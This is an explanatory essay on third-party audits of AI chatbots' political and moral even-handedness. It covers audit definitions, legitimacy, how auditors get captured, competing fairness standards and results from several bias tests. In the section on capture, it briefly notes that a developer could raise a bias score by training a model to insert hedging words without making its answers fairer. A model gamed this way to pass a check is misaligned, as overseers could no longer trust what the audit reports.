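# Third-party AI audits on contested value questions: who writes the tests, and how to keep auditors from being captured

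## What a third-party audit of AI values is, and what makes one legitimate

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body outside the company that develops the system assesses the system or the company against stated criteria. Many such audits look for security holes or dangerous capabilities. Others examine values, such as whether a chatbot leans towards one political party, whether it treats different groups of people fairly, and what moral views its answers express. On many of these questions, auditors have no neutral answer key, a difficulty that security tests mostly avoid.

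Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a persuasive essay in favour of banning abortion after fifteen weeks, and another asks for one against the ban. The first user gets three detailed paragraphs, while the second gets a few bullet points and a reminder that people disagree. Most readers would probably call that unfair. But the essays could also be equally long and differ in the quality of their evidence, the number of caveats, or the warmth of their tone. Somebody has to decide which of these differences count, how large a difference to tolerate, and who reads the essays.

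Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built a test like this. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making the same kind of request from two opposing political sides. Abortion is one of the 60 broad categories listed in the test's public repository. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The test also measures how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. On even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

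To its credit, Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, and its own models did not score highest. But the company chose the topics, wrote the rubric, supplied the grader and tested its own models alongside its competitors'. The test conditions were also uneven. Claude ran with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to which Anthropic had recently added instructions on political even-handedness. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic disclosed this difference and acknowledged that system prompts can change the scores appreciably.

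### Evaluations, audits and the people who do them

An audit involves much more than an evaluation, though people use the two words almost interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

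In the abortion case, running the paired prompts is an evaluation, and the prompts, scoring rules and graders together make up the evaluation suite. An outsider who reruns the suite to check Anthropic's 95% figure is doing verification. An auditor would also ask how the company picked its topics, whether it left out any runs, and whether it tested the same chatbot that the public uses.

Certification and accreditation apply to the auditors. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses "certification" for recognising the competence of individual professionals and "accreditation" for an official body's assessment of the organisations that employ them. So an accredited firm might send certified auditors to carry out an audit that includes several evaluations. The 15 professionals and experts in the field interviewed for the paper disagreed about who should grant either credential.

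The other set of terms describes the auditor's relationship to the developer. Anthropic's own testing of Claude is a first-party assessment. Groves and colleagues call an outside auditor under contract to the developer "second-party" and keep "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with it, though they concede that the line is often unclear in practice. In ordinary usage, any outside body counts as a third party, paid or not.

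Whether an auditor has a contract with the company is a rather crude guide to its independence. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, looks instead at who decides which systems the auditor examines, what questions it may ask and whether the findings are published, and at whether the auditor hopes for a long relationship with the company. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. The hiring company HireVue retained an auditing firm, ORCAA, and released the report only to people who accepted a legal agreement. The report contained no statement on how far HireVue had influenced its wording. A rival company, pymetrics, worked with academics who published their contract, protocol and budget. It paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Both audits involved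 money and a fixed scope, but an outsider has much more reason to trust the pymetrics audit. Other scholars still criticised it for apparent conflicts of interest.

The laws and bills on checking AI systems that Bogen describes don't target chatbots' politics. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms and search engines, and its AI Act requires conformity assessments, which check that the provider of a high-risk system has procedures such as risk management in place. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had outside auditors check compliance with rules on harms such as mass casualties. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to safety and security. As of late 2026, testing for political and moral slant is largely left to whoever chooses to do it.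 Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models. OpenAI announced that its testing had found GPT-5 less politically biased than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The Washington Post modelled its test of leading chatbots on more than two dozen political questions written by academics at Dartmouth and Stanford (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Brookings, a think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. *Political bias in AI*, a test by the software vendor Trakkr, draws on about 4,400 answers from six models. A US executive order also requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Brundage and colleagues would call hardly any of this auditing, since their definition of a frontier AI audit requires deep access to non-public information and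 most of these testers see only what any customer sees.

### Which questions can have an answer key

The results are hard to compare. The Decoder reported that in the Post's test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 43% of the time and presented both sides the other 57%. This does not contradict Anthropic's figures, because Anthropic had scored earlier models, and one test asked models to argue a side while the other asked open questions. Still, there is nowhere to look up whether Claude is fair on abortion.

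Some questions about abortion have a ground truth, meaning an answer that anyone can check independently of their values. One example is what share of abortions in the United States take place after fifteen weeks. A statistician who favours a ban and one who opposes it should get roughly the same figure from the same health records, even though people argue about this, sometimes bitterly. An auditor can therefore mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong.

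Whether the law should protect a fetus at fifteen weeks is a contested value question. Informed people disagree about it because they weigh values differently, and they can still disagree when they accept the same medical and statistical findings. The question may still have a correct answer, and many people on both sides think it does, but they have no way to check an answer without relying on the values in dispute. An auditor who wrote an answer key would be recording their own position, and a chatbot's score would measure its agreement with the auditor.

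Many of the questions people type mix facts with value judgments. Take "Is a fifteen-week limit moderate?" Anyone can look up where other countries set their limits, but not which countries are the right comparison, how much weight to give the exceptions in each law, or whether being in the middle of a range makes a policy reasonable. Auditors should separate the parts of such a question and use an answer key only for the factual part. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its aims for Claude, which call for factual accuracy on every topic and for several perspectives where there is a lack of "empirical or moral consensus". But that phrase covers two different situations, because new evidence can end an empirical dispute and may leave a moral one unchanged. Somebody also has to decide whether a consensus exists, and partisans fight over that too.

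An auditor can avoid some value judgments by measuring the chatbot's conduct and ignoring its opinions. Whether a model wrote one essay and refused the other is a plain fact, and so is the length of each. But the auditor still has to choose which facts matter, and that choice depends on values. Anthropic notes that models would rarely pass a test that required words like "although" at the same point in both essays. A test that compared only length would miss slanted wording. The company settled on what it calls "a happy medium", which seems reasonable, but it could not have determined from evidence where that medium lies.

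Agreement between graders can't replace the missing answer key either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same even-handedness verdict 92% of the time, against 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This is good evidence that the two models apply one rubric consistently, but it doesn't show that the rubric captures fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most on Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether a reader sides with Claude's grading or GPT-5's depends on whether they think this kind of evasion is unfair or harmless.

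The same kind of standoff occurs over much drier subjects. Bogen recounts a fair-lending review of the loan company Upstart, in which the monitor and the company reached an impasse over whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory lending model existed. They could not agree on how to account for statistical uncertainty in the measurements. That technical choice also determines how sure a monitor must be that a model is fairer before a lender has to take it seriously.

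### Why anyone should accept the findings

An auditor without an answer key needs legitimacy, which is the standing to have its findings accepted, even by people who dislike them. Political theorists have spent decades on a similar problem in the European Union, where officials far removed from voters make binding decisions. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she sums up the three as participation by the people, results for the people and process with the people. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge the process by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

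The fit with auditing is imperfect, because an auditor has no electorate. But the three parts translate fairly well into questions about the abortion test:

- Input: did people who would ban abortion and people who would permit it both have a say in what counts as a fair answer?
- Throughput: did the auditor fix the scoring rules in advance, disclose its funders, treat every developer alike and hear complaints?
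- Output: are the findings sound, and do chatbots serve their users better because of them?

Schmidt and Wood explain that scholars often treat participation (input) and results (output) as able to make up for each other. Good results can excuse limited participation, and citizens who approved a policy may forgive its bad results. But even an excellent process cannot replace participation or results, and a bad one can cast doubt on both.

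This is a particular problem for auditors of values. An auditor can earn output legitimacy on a question of fact by showing that its findings were correct. On a contested value question it can show less, perhaps that others get the same numbers when they rerun the test, or that people on each side recognise their own view in the essays it passed. Its legitimacy therefore depends more on who had a say, and if Schmidt and Wood are right, a group of like-minded auditors cannot make up for the missing views with careful paperwork.

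Real testers tend to have one part of legitimacy and lack another. Anthropic did fairly well on transparency. It listed its test's limitations, and it corrected and logged an error in how often Sonnet 4.5 acknowledges opposing views (35% of responses, not 28%). But it did not report giving outside political groups any say in the standard. The Post is outside the AI industry and disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI. The partnership does not seem to have made it lenient, since Schaul reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. But readers who distrust both newspapers and universities had no part in choosing the questions. The White House is nearly the reverse case. An elected president has some claim to speak for voters, but the executive order led Democrats to fear that AI would tilt right, as one would expect when one side of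 a dispute defines neutrality. A commission with equal numbers from each party would represent both sides better, but it might deadlock, or trade away every revealing question, and produce nothing useful.

### How capture enters an audit

An auditor is captured when its choices are consistently skewed towards one party's interests, whether or not anyone takes a bribe. A mistake, even a bad one, is not capture unless the auditor's errors keep favouring the same side.

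Money is the most familiar way to capture an auditor. Bogen points out that an auditor with full editorial control may still soften its findings in the hope of more work, from the same client or from other companies watching. A company that picks its own auditor can also shop around for a lenient one. One remedy is to give someone else a say in the choice. When Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing ads, the company could propose an independent reviewer, but the government could object and ask a court to choose another.

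Control over access gives developers a less visible kind of influence over auditors. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually share non-public information with outsiders under bespoke contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator embedded in the company has the most access and may also have the most to lose. METR, a research organisation that runs evaluations with leading AI developers, has said that people should not mistake this work for meaningful oversight. Social ties also matter, because the field is small and an auditor's next job may be at the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves between auditors and developers in either direction.

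Auditors can be ideologically biased even if nobody pays them to be. If everyone who writes an audit's abortion prompts holds similar views on abortion, wording that sounds neutral to them may sound loaded to half the country, and no colleague will be there to object.

Governments can pressure both developers and auditors. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence that anyone manipulated the scores. Brookings warned that pressure on developers to please officials by leaning conservative would undermine trust in chatbots. But in its own tests, only Grok had changed significantly with the shift in Washington's politics.

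An audit is a chain of decisions, and these pressures bear on different links.

| Step | What someone decides in the abortion case | Main routes of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Whether fairness means equally good essays, equal caveats or something else | Ideology, state pressure |
| Write the items | Which abortion policies to include, and whether a prompt has "fetus" or "unborn child" in it | Ideology, social ties |
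| Score the answers | Who or what grades the essays, and which version of the chatbot they come from | Ideology, access |
| Pay the auditor | Whose money funds the work, and who picks the firm | Money, appointment |
| Publish | Whether a bad result comes out, how soon and in whose words | Money, access, state pressure |
| Act on the finding | Whether the developer retrains the model or a buyer cancels a contract | Money, state pressure |

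The order is a little misleading, since an auditor knows who is paying long before sending the invoice. Capture is also hardest to detect in the early steps. A second inspector with another instrument can expose a slanted reading of factory smoke, but if an auditor slants the definition of a fair essay, a second auditor can only offer a different definition.

The last step can fail in two ways. The developer may do nothing about the results. Bogen cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their internal evaluations. To prevent this, the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of the largest online platforms to include suggested improvements and a timeframe in any report that is not entirely positive. The developer may also raise its score without fixing the problem. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives detects words such as "however" and "although",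 so a developer could improve its result by training a model to add them to both abortion essays, even if neither essay became fairer.

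## What counts as a fair answer, and why audits disagree

The first decision in that chain is how to define a fair answer, and testers have at least six definitions to choose from. A chatbot can easily pass under one and fail under another. Suppose a user asks neutrally whether the law should ban abortion after fifteen weeks.

Anthropic's paired prompts test whether a model treats mirrored requests equally. This standard suits requests for essays but works less well for plain questions, because someone asking a plain question hasn't taken a side for a tester to reverse.

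A tester could instead compare the answer with the parties' positions and require it to be equally close to each. This is easy to explain, but it ties fairness to whatever the parties currently say. If one party moves to an extreme, the midpoint moves too, and an answer that was fair under this test can count as slanted a few months later. In a country with eight parties, there may be no midpoint.

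Judging fairness by closeness to median opinion uses the public as the reference point instead of the parties. Schaul touched on this standard in the Washington Post's test, noting that two models argued against the death penalty although most Americans support it, according to Gallup. But majorities can be wrong, and the median differs between countries, so a chatbot that followed it would have to give different answers about abortion in different countries.

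Refusing to answer treats both sides alike because it helps neither. Understandably, Anthropic and OpenAI both count unjustified refusals against a model, since a refusal gives no help to someone who is sixteen weeks pregnant and wants to understand the abortion debate.

An auditor may also care only whether an answer is accurate, whichever side it helps. It seems hard to find a better standard for factual questions, where forced balance can look absurd. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall recalls that when Google's Gemini was asked in 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more, it said that was up to each individual to decide. But this standard doesn't settle whether to ban abortion at fifteen weeks.

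The last standard, perceived slant, counts an answer as fair if readers across the political spectrum see no lean in it. Hall, who helped develop this approach, concedes that readers may not see a correct answer as neutral (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

These standards conflict in real cases. The Post asked six models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the US economy. A tester who wants both sides of every question presented would have to call this the fairest of the six answers, while someone who cares about human rights might call it the worst.

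### Why full neutrality is out of reach

None of the six standards is neutral in every sense, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that nothing could be. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. A chatbot that aims for it has already endorsed tolerance and civility, which are themselves values. Moderate views are political positions too. A fifteen-week limit, for example, is a compromise that many people on both sides reject. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a chatbot had succeeded either, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden.

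They add a technical argument. Developers train models on text and human feedback that carry people's biases. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so it could be neutral on average but slanted in a particular reply.

The philosophical points are persuasive, but they prove less than the paper's title suggests. They show that every standard favours someone, but some standards may do so much less than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A chatbot that writes essays on both sides of the abortion debate is closer to neutral than one that writes for only one side, even if neither is fully neutral. The point about varying answers is weaker, at least for auditors, who can repeat a question. The Post asked each of its questions five times.

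Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality. Four apply to a single answer (the output level), three to one chatbot's behaviour across many answers (the system level), and one to the whole market of chatbots (the ecosystem level).

| Level | Technique | In the abortion case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | People lose information they may need, and refusing only one side creates a bias |
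| Output | Avoidance | It describes current abortion law and does not judge the ban | Users may be frustrated, or take the description as an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable positions | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The answer can still sway people who have read the label |
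| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives users in Texas and California the same answer | It cannot adapt to the user, and the common answer may itself lean |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own leaning | It may reinforce what people already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Disclosure does not remove the bias |
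| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Users need to know each chatbot's leaning, and developers rarely publish it |

Fisher and colleagues grade the techniques on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on agency. They write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M should give about the same answer to a question x whether the data it holds on the user are K or L. This is a much narrower requirement than neutrality, since a chatbot that urged every user to support the abortion ban would meet it. Neutrality through diversity has a similar gap. Its formal condition requires only that answers vary enough between models, so a market of chatbots ranging from mildly to fiercely left-wing could meet it.

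Fisher and colleagues also tried their framework on existing models. They sorted questions by type and decided which technique suited each. On political opinions they wanted several viewpoints. GPT-4o supplied them 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 in 8%. On universal rights they wanted a direct answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short by offering several viewpoints on 69% of those questions. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a small human check found 75% agreement. A government that rejects some of those rights would presumably have rated Claude's answers more highly, so the exercise is most useful for showing that someone has to decide which questions deserve balance.

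The paper includes objections to its own argument. One is that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible, because people who first accept some values, such as tolerance, could justify political principles without claiming that one way of life is superior. This objection is probably the most helpful for auditors, because they can state those starting values openly and then check whether a chatbot applies them to both sides.

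Another objection is that neutrality may be undesirable even in moderation. Developers have free speech rights, an answer that covers every view can overwhelm the reader, and research suggests that people prefer models that agree with them. The evidence on that last point is mixed. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, although members of each party rated answers that leaned their own way higher than their opponents did.

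### What the main audits found

Anthropic's November 2025 test used paired prompts across nine types of task, from persuasive essays to jokes, and weighted every pair equally, regardless of how much voters cared about the topic. Even within this test, the ranking depends on the measure. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on even-handedness, but Opus acknowledged opposing views more often, in 46% of its responses compared with 34% for Grok.

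Claude's scores have since risen. In April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95%, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

The newer models may well be fairer, but the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot looked for the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error behind the 99% and found none of them. Its article, *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), also reports its own small test, in which a judge from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but doesn't confirm it, because a model with a true pass rate of 92% would still have a one-in-twenty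 chance of passing all 36. And when three models all score 99% on Anthropic's test, it can do little to distinguish them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at their worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

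OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The number is so small partly because most conversations aren't about politics. Anthropic found that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still far below what other testers have found, so either real questions are much milder than testers' questions, or OpenAI defines bias more narrowly, or both. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers said the public probably perceives more bias than they had found.

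Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford measured that perception. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans the answers in head-to-head comparisons, without naming the models. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, Harrison writes, while Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant.

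In June 2026 the Post reused these questions with newer models. It limited answers to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each one contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only a left-leaning position: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (built by the right-wing site Gab on "conservative principles"), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic objected that the test did not resemble ordinary use and that Claude usually has more room for context. The objection is reasonable, but the word limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words 93% of the time.

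Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to write texts rather than state opinions. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, they took 107 policy proposals, 97 of them from online quizzes that match voters with parties. They inserted each proposal into 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions, each in neutral, favourable and hostile versions. The models produced 148,302 responses, which Gemini 2.5 Flash classified on a five-step scale from wholly for the proposal (+2) to wholly against it (−2). The researchers then compared each model's average on the neutral prompts with the positions of the eight parties in parliament.

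In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Chalmers University of Technology announced the results of a study it led. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. GPT was the most balanced, writing mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. For example, it averaged +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about zero.

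That title may be too generous. The quizzes have no neutral option, so the parties' positions are always 1 or 2 points from zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would average zero on every proposal, and its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. The party with the mildest answers would therefore look closest, whatever its politics.

The models also tended to agree with whatever the prompt proposed. When the wording was neutral, none of them wrote mostly against any proposal. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. Some of the apparent moderation could therefore come from models agreeing with proposals from both sides. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the wording and choice of proposals may have affected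 the results, and they had not finished checking the classifier against human coders.

Researchers in Denmark gave chatbots a candidate quiz from the 2022 election and found that all the most popular ones tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). This is less reassuring than the other Nordic result, but both can be right, because asking a model to fill in a quiz is very different from asking it for a speech.

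Most of these testers sent their questions to a bare model through a programming interface, with no conversation history, but the public uses chatbots that remember earlier conversations. To test whether memory changes the answers, a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Each user's account sent the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing the memory setting. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations.

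The findings are preliminary, and the effect is small. Two answers with different memory settings differed by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two answers with memory off. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Still, the findings are evidence that ChatGPT is not uniformly neutral, which a tester without access to real accounts would have missed.

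### Splitting a disagreement into its parts

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, because agencies often give the same company conflicting scores. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies. An earlier version covered five and found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

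Their method splits the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what an agency covers. One may count a company's lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is how an agency assesses what it covers. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Weight is how much each item counts towards the total. Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight.

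In an invented example of this split for chatbots, two auditors score the same model from 0 (fair) to 10 (slanted). Auditor A covers abortion and taxes, gives them 2 and 4, and reports an average of 3. Auditor B covers abortion, taxes and immigration, gives them 6, 4 and 8, and reports an average of 6. Without immigration, B's average would be 5, so scope accounts for 1 point of the 3-point gap. Measurement accounts for the other 2, because the auditors scored the abortion answers differently. Weight contributes nothing, because both auditors count each topic equally. If B had counted abortion twice, B's average on the two shared topics would have been higher than 5, and the increase would be due to weight.

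Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on specific categories. Chatbot auditors could easily do the same, for example by reading Grok's answers with Elon Musk in mind. The Stanford study guarded against this by hiding the models' names. Schaul's article does not say whether the Post's reporter knew which model wrote each answer.

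Before applying the split, an auditor has to check that both tests examined the same model. GPT-5.5 was the most slanted model in the Post's test, while GPT was the most balanced in the Swedish study. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than the testers, because Bruinsma and colleagues tested a version called GPT Chat Latest. DeepSeek's models looked neutral to Stanford's respondents in 2025 and left-leaning to the Post a year later. The two teams asked similar questions but used different methods, and DeepSeek had released new models in between, so we can't tell from these figures whether the change in method or the change in models mattered more.

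Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro allow a better comparison because the Post and the Swedish team both tested versions with these names within a few months of each other.

| Part | Washington Post | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than two dozen questions on US politics, such as the electoral college and single-payer health care | 107 Swedish proposals, in Swedish, each in 77 writing tasks |
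| Measurement | Answers of up to 30 words, which a reporter marked as left, right or both | Longer texts, which an AI model marked as for or against the proposal; the researchers then compared the averages with party positions |
| Weight | Every question counts equally | Every proposal counts equally |

DeepSeek seems to be clearly on the left in the Post's test but in the middle in the Swedish one. Scope could explain much of the difference, since public health care for everyone divides American parties far more than Swedish ones, and most of the Swedish proposals have no counterpart in the Post's list. Measurement probably matters too. The Post counted an answer as left-leaning if it contained only left-leaning arguments. The Swedish researchers recorded support for a proposal, whichever side had proposed it, so a model that agreed with left-wing and right-wing proposals alike would end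 up near the middle. Weight can explain little directly, since both teams counted every item equally, although the Swedish test had 16 proposals on the economy and 8 on education, which gives the economy twice as much influence as education on the averages.

The two tests largely agree where their subjects overlap. The Decoder reports that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights in the Post's test, although it leaned left more often overall. In the Swedish test, Grok averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other models averaged +0.83. The two teams found the same exception even though they used different languages, tasks and scoring. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement about Grok comes from how many questions each team asked about gender, crime and migration.

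This analysis interprets published results, and it can't provide percentages like those for ESG ratings. To get them, someone would have to ask one model both sets of questions on the same day and score every answer both ways. The disagreement would come from measurement if DeepSeek's answers to the Swedish proposals looked left-leaning under the Post's scoring, and from the questions if they still looked moderate.

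### Does disagreement make the audits worthless?

Audits have ranked ChatGPT's model both first and last, but some of the widest gaps between results arise because the audits measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI tested four chatbots, including Claude, and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This is compatible with Anthropic's 99%. A chatbot could write two equally thorough abortion essays with a wrong statistic in each, which would pass Anthropic's test and fail Forum AI's.

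Tests with different methods also agree to some extent. A Google model scored highest for even-handedness in Anthropic's 2025 test, Stanford's respondents saw Google's models as the least slanted, and Gemini gave by far the most two-sided answers to the Post. These were different versions, so the pattern is better evidence about Google's general approach than about any one model. Still, this agreement would be unlikely if the tests measured only noise. When Anthropic regraded the same answers with GPT-5 in place of Claude, the two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for acknowledging opposing views.

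The sceptic has a stronger case when a second tester repeats the same test and gets a different result. Google told the Post it could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The article does not say whether the companies used the same models and instructions as the Post. If they did, their results would count heavily against the Post's figures. If they tried their public apps instead, the results would only confirm that the apps and the bare models behave differently.

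The defence that two audits measure different things can also excuse a bad audit, because an auditor with a sloppy test can always say that it measures something unusual. Credit ratings can eventually be checked against which companies failed to repay their debts. ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome like this, so they will continue to diverge, according to Berg (2025), in a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*. Chatbot audits on contested value questions are in the same position or a worse one. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) could at least show that ESG scores contain some signal by relating them to stock returns, but there is no market return for checking whether an essay about abortion was fair. The defence is therefore convincing only when auditors say in advance which standard they are applying and others who apply it to the same model get similar results.

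A single compulsory standard would remove much of the disagreement, and Anthropic has called for a shared one. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose a compulsory standard for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The argument also applies to chatbots. If even-handedness on paired prompts became the only test, developers would train for it, and no audit would check for the changes that Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT's answers when it has stored information about the user. Hall wants outside bodies to check that developers are clear about how their models handle disputed questions, without imposing one way of handling them.

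Auditors could share their records without agreeing on a definition of fairness. If each published the exact model version, the date, the full instructions and every answer, other researchers could use one team's rules to rescore the answers another team collected. The Post has put its code online. Publishing these records would also make it harder for a developer to quote a favourable percentage as proof that its chatbot is "unbiased", since anyone could see which of the six standards the percentage was based on.

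## Choosing who writes the tests

In practice, whoever writes a test also decides what counts as a fair answer. Candidates include the developer, a public agency, academics, a panel of experts from both parties, a representative sample of the public, advocates from opposing camps, and the people the answers affect most.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a small number of academic laboratories, industry consortia and other organisations that currently produce most of the test suites used for serious comparisons of leading models. Most of them are tied to the systems they test through employment, funding or access.

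### Criteria from safety testing

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose who writes a test. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is mainly about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The first step is to identify which organisations are capable of developing a given test. The second is to decide which of those is most suitable, considering who would be fastest and who is independent enough. The abstract mentions nine criteria, but the memo lists only eight, four about the risk and four about the testing method.

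| Criterion | What it asks | Does it work without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Who has the subject expertise? | Partly. Doctors know the medical facts about abortion, but nobody has expertise that settles whether to ban it |
| Sensitive information | Does the author need classified data? | Yes, but it rarely matters for political questions |
| Urgency | How soon could harm occur, and who can work fastest? | Yes, though speed favours whoever already has a test, which is often the developer |
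| Incentive to prevent the harm | Whose interests match the public's? | No. People disagree about what the harm is |
| Access to the model | Does the author need more access than ordinary users have? | Yes |
| Cost | Who can afford the work? | Yes |
| Technical skill | Who knows how to draw out the model's behaviour? | Yes |
| Verifiability and documentation | Could an outsider tell whether the test works? | Partly. Others can rerun the test but can't confirm that it measures fairness |

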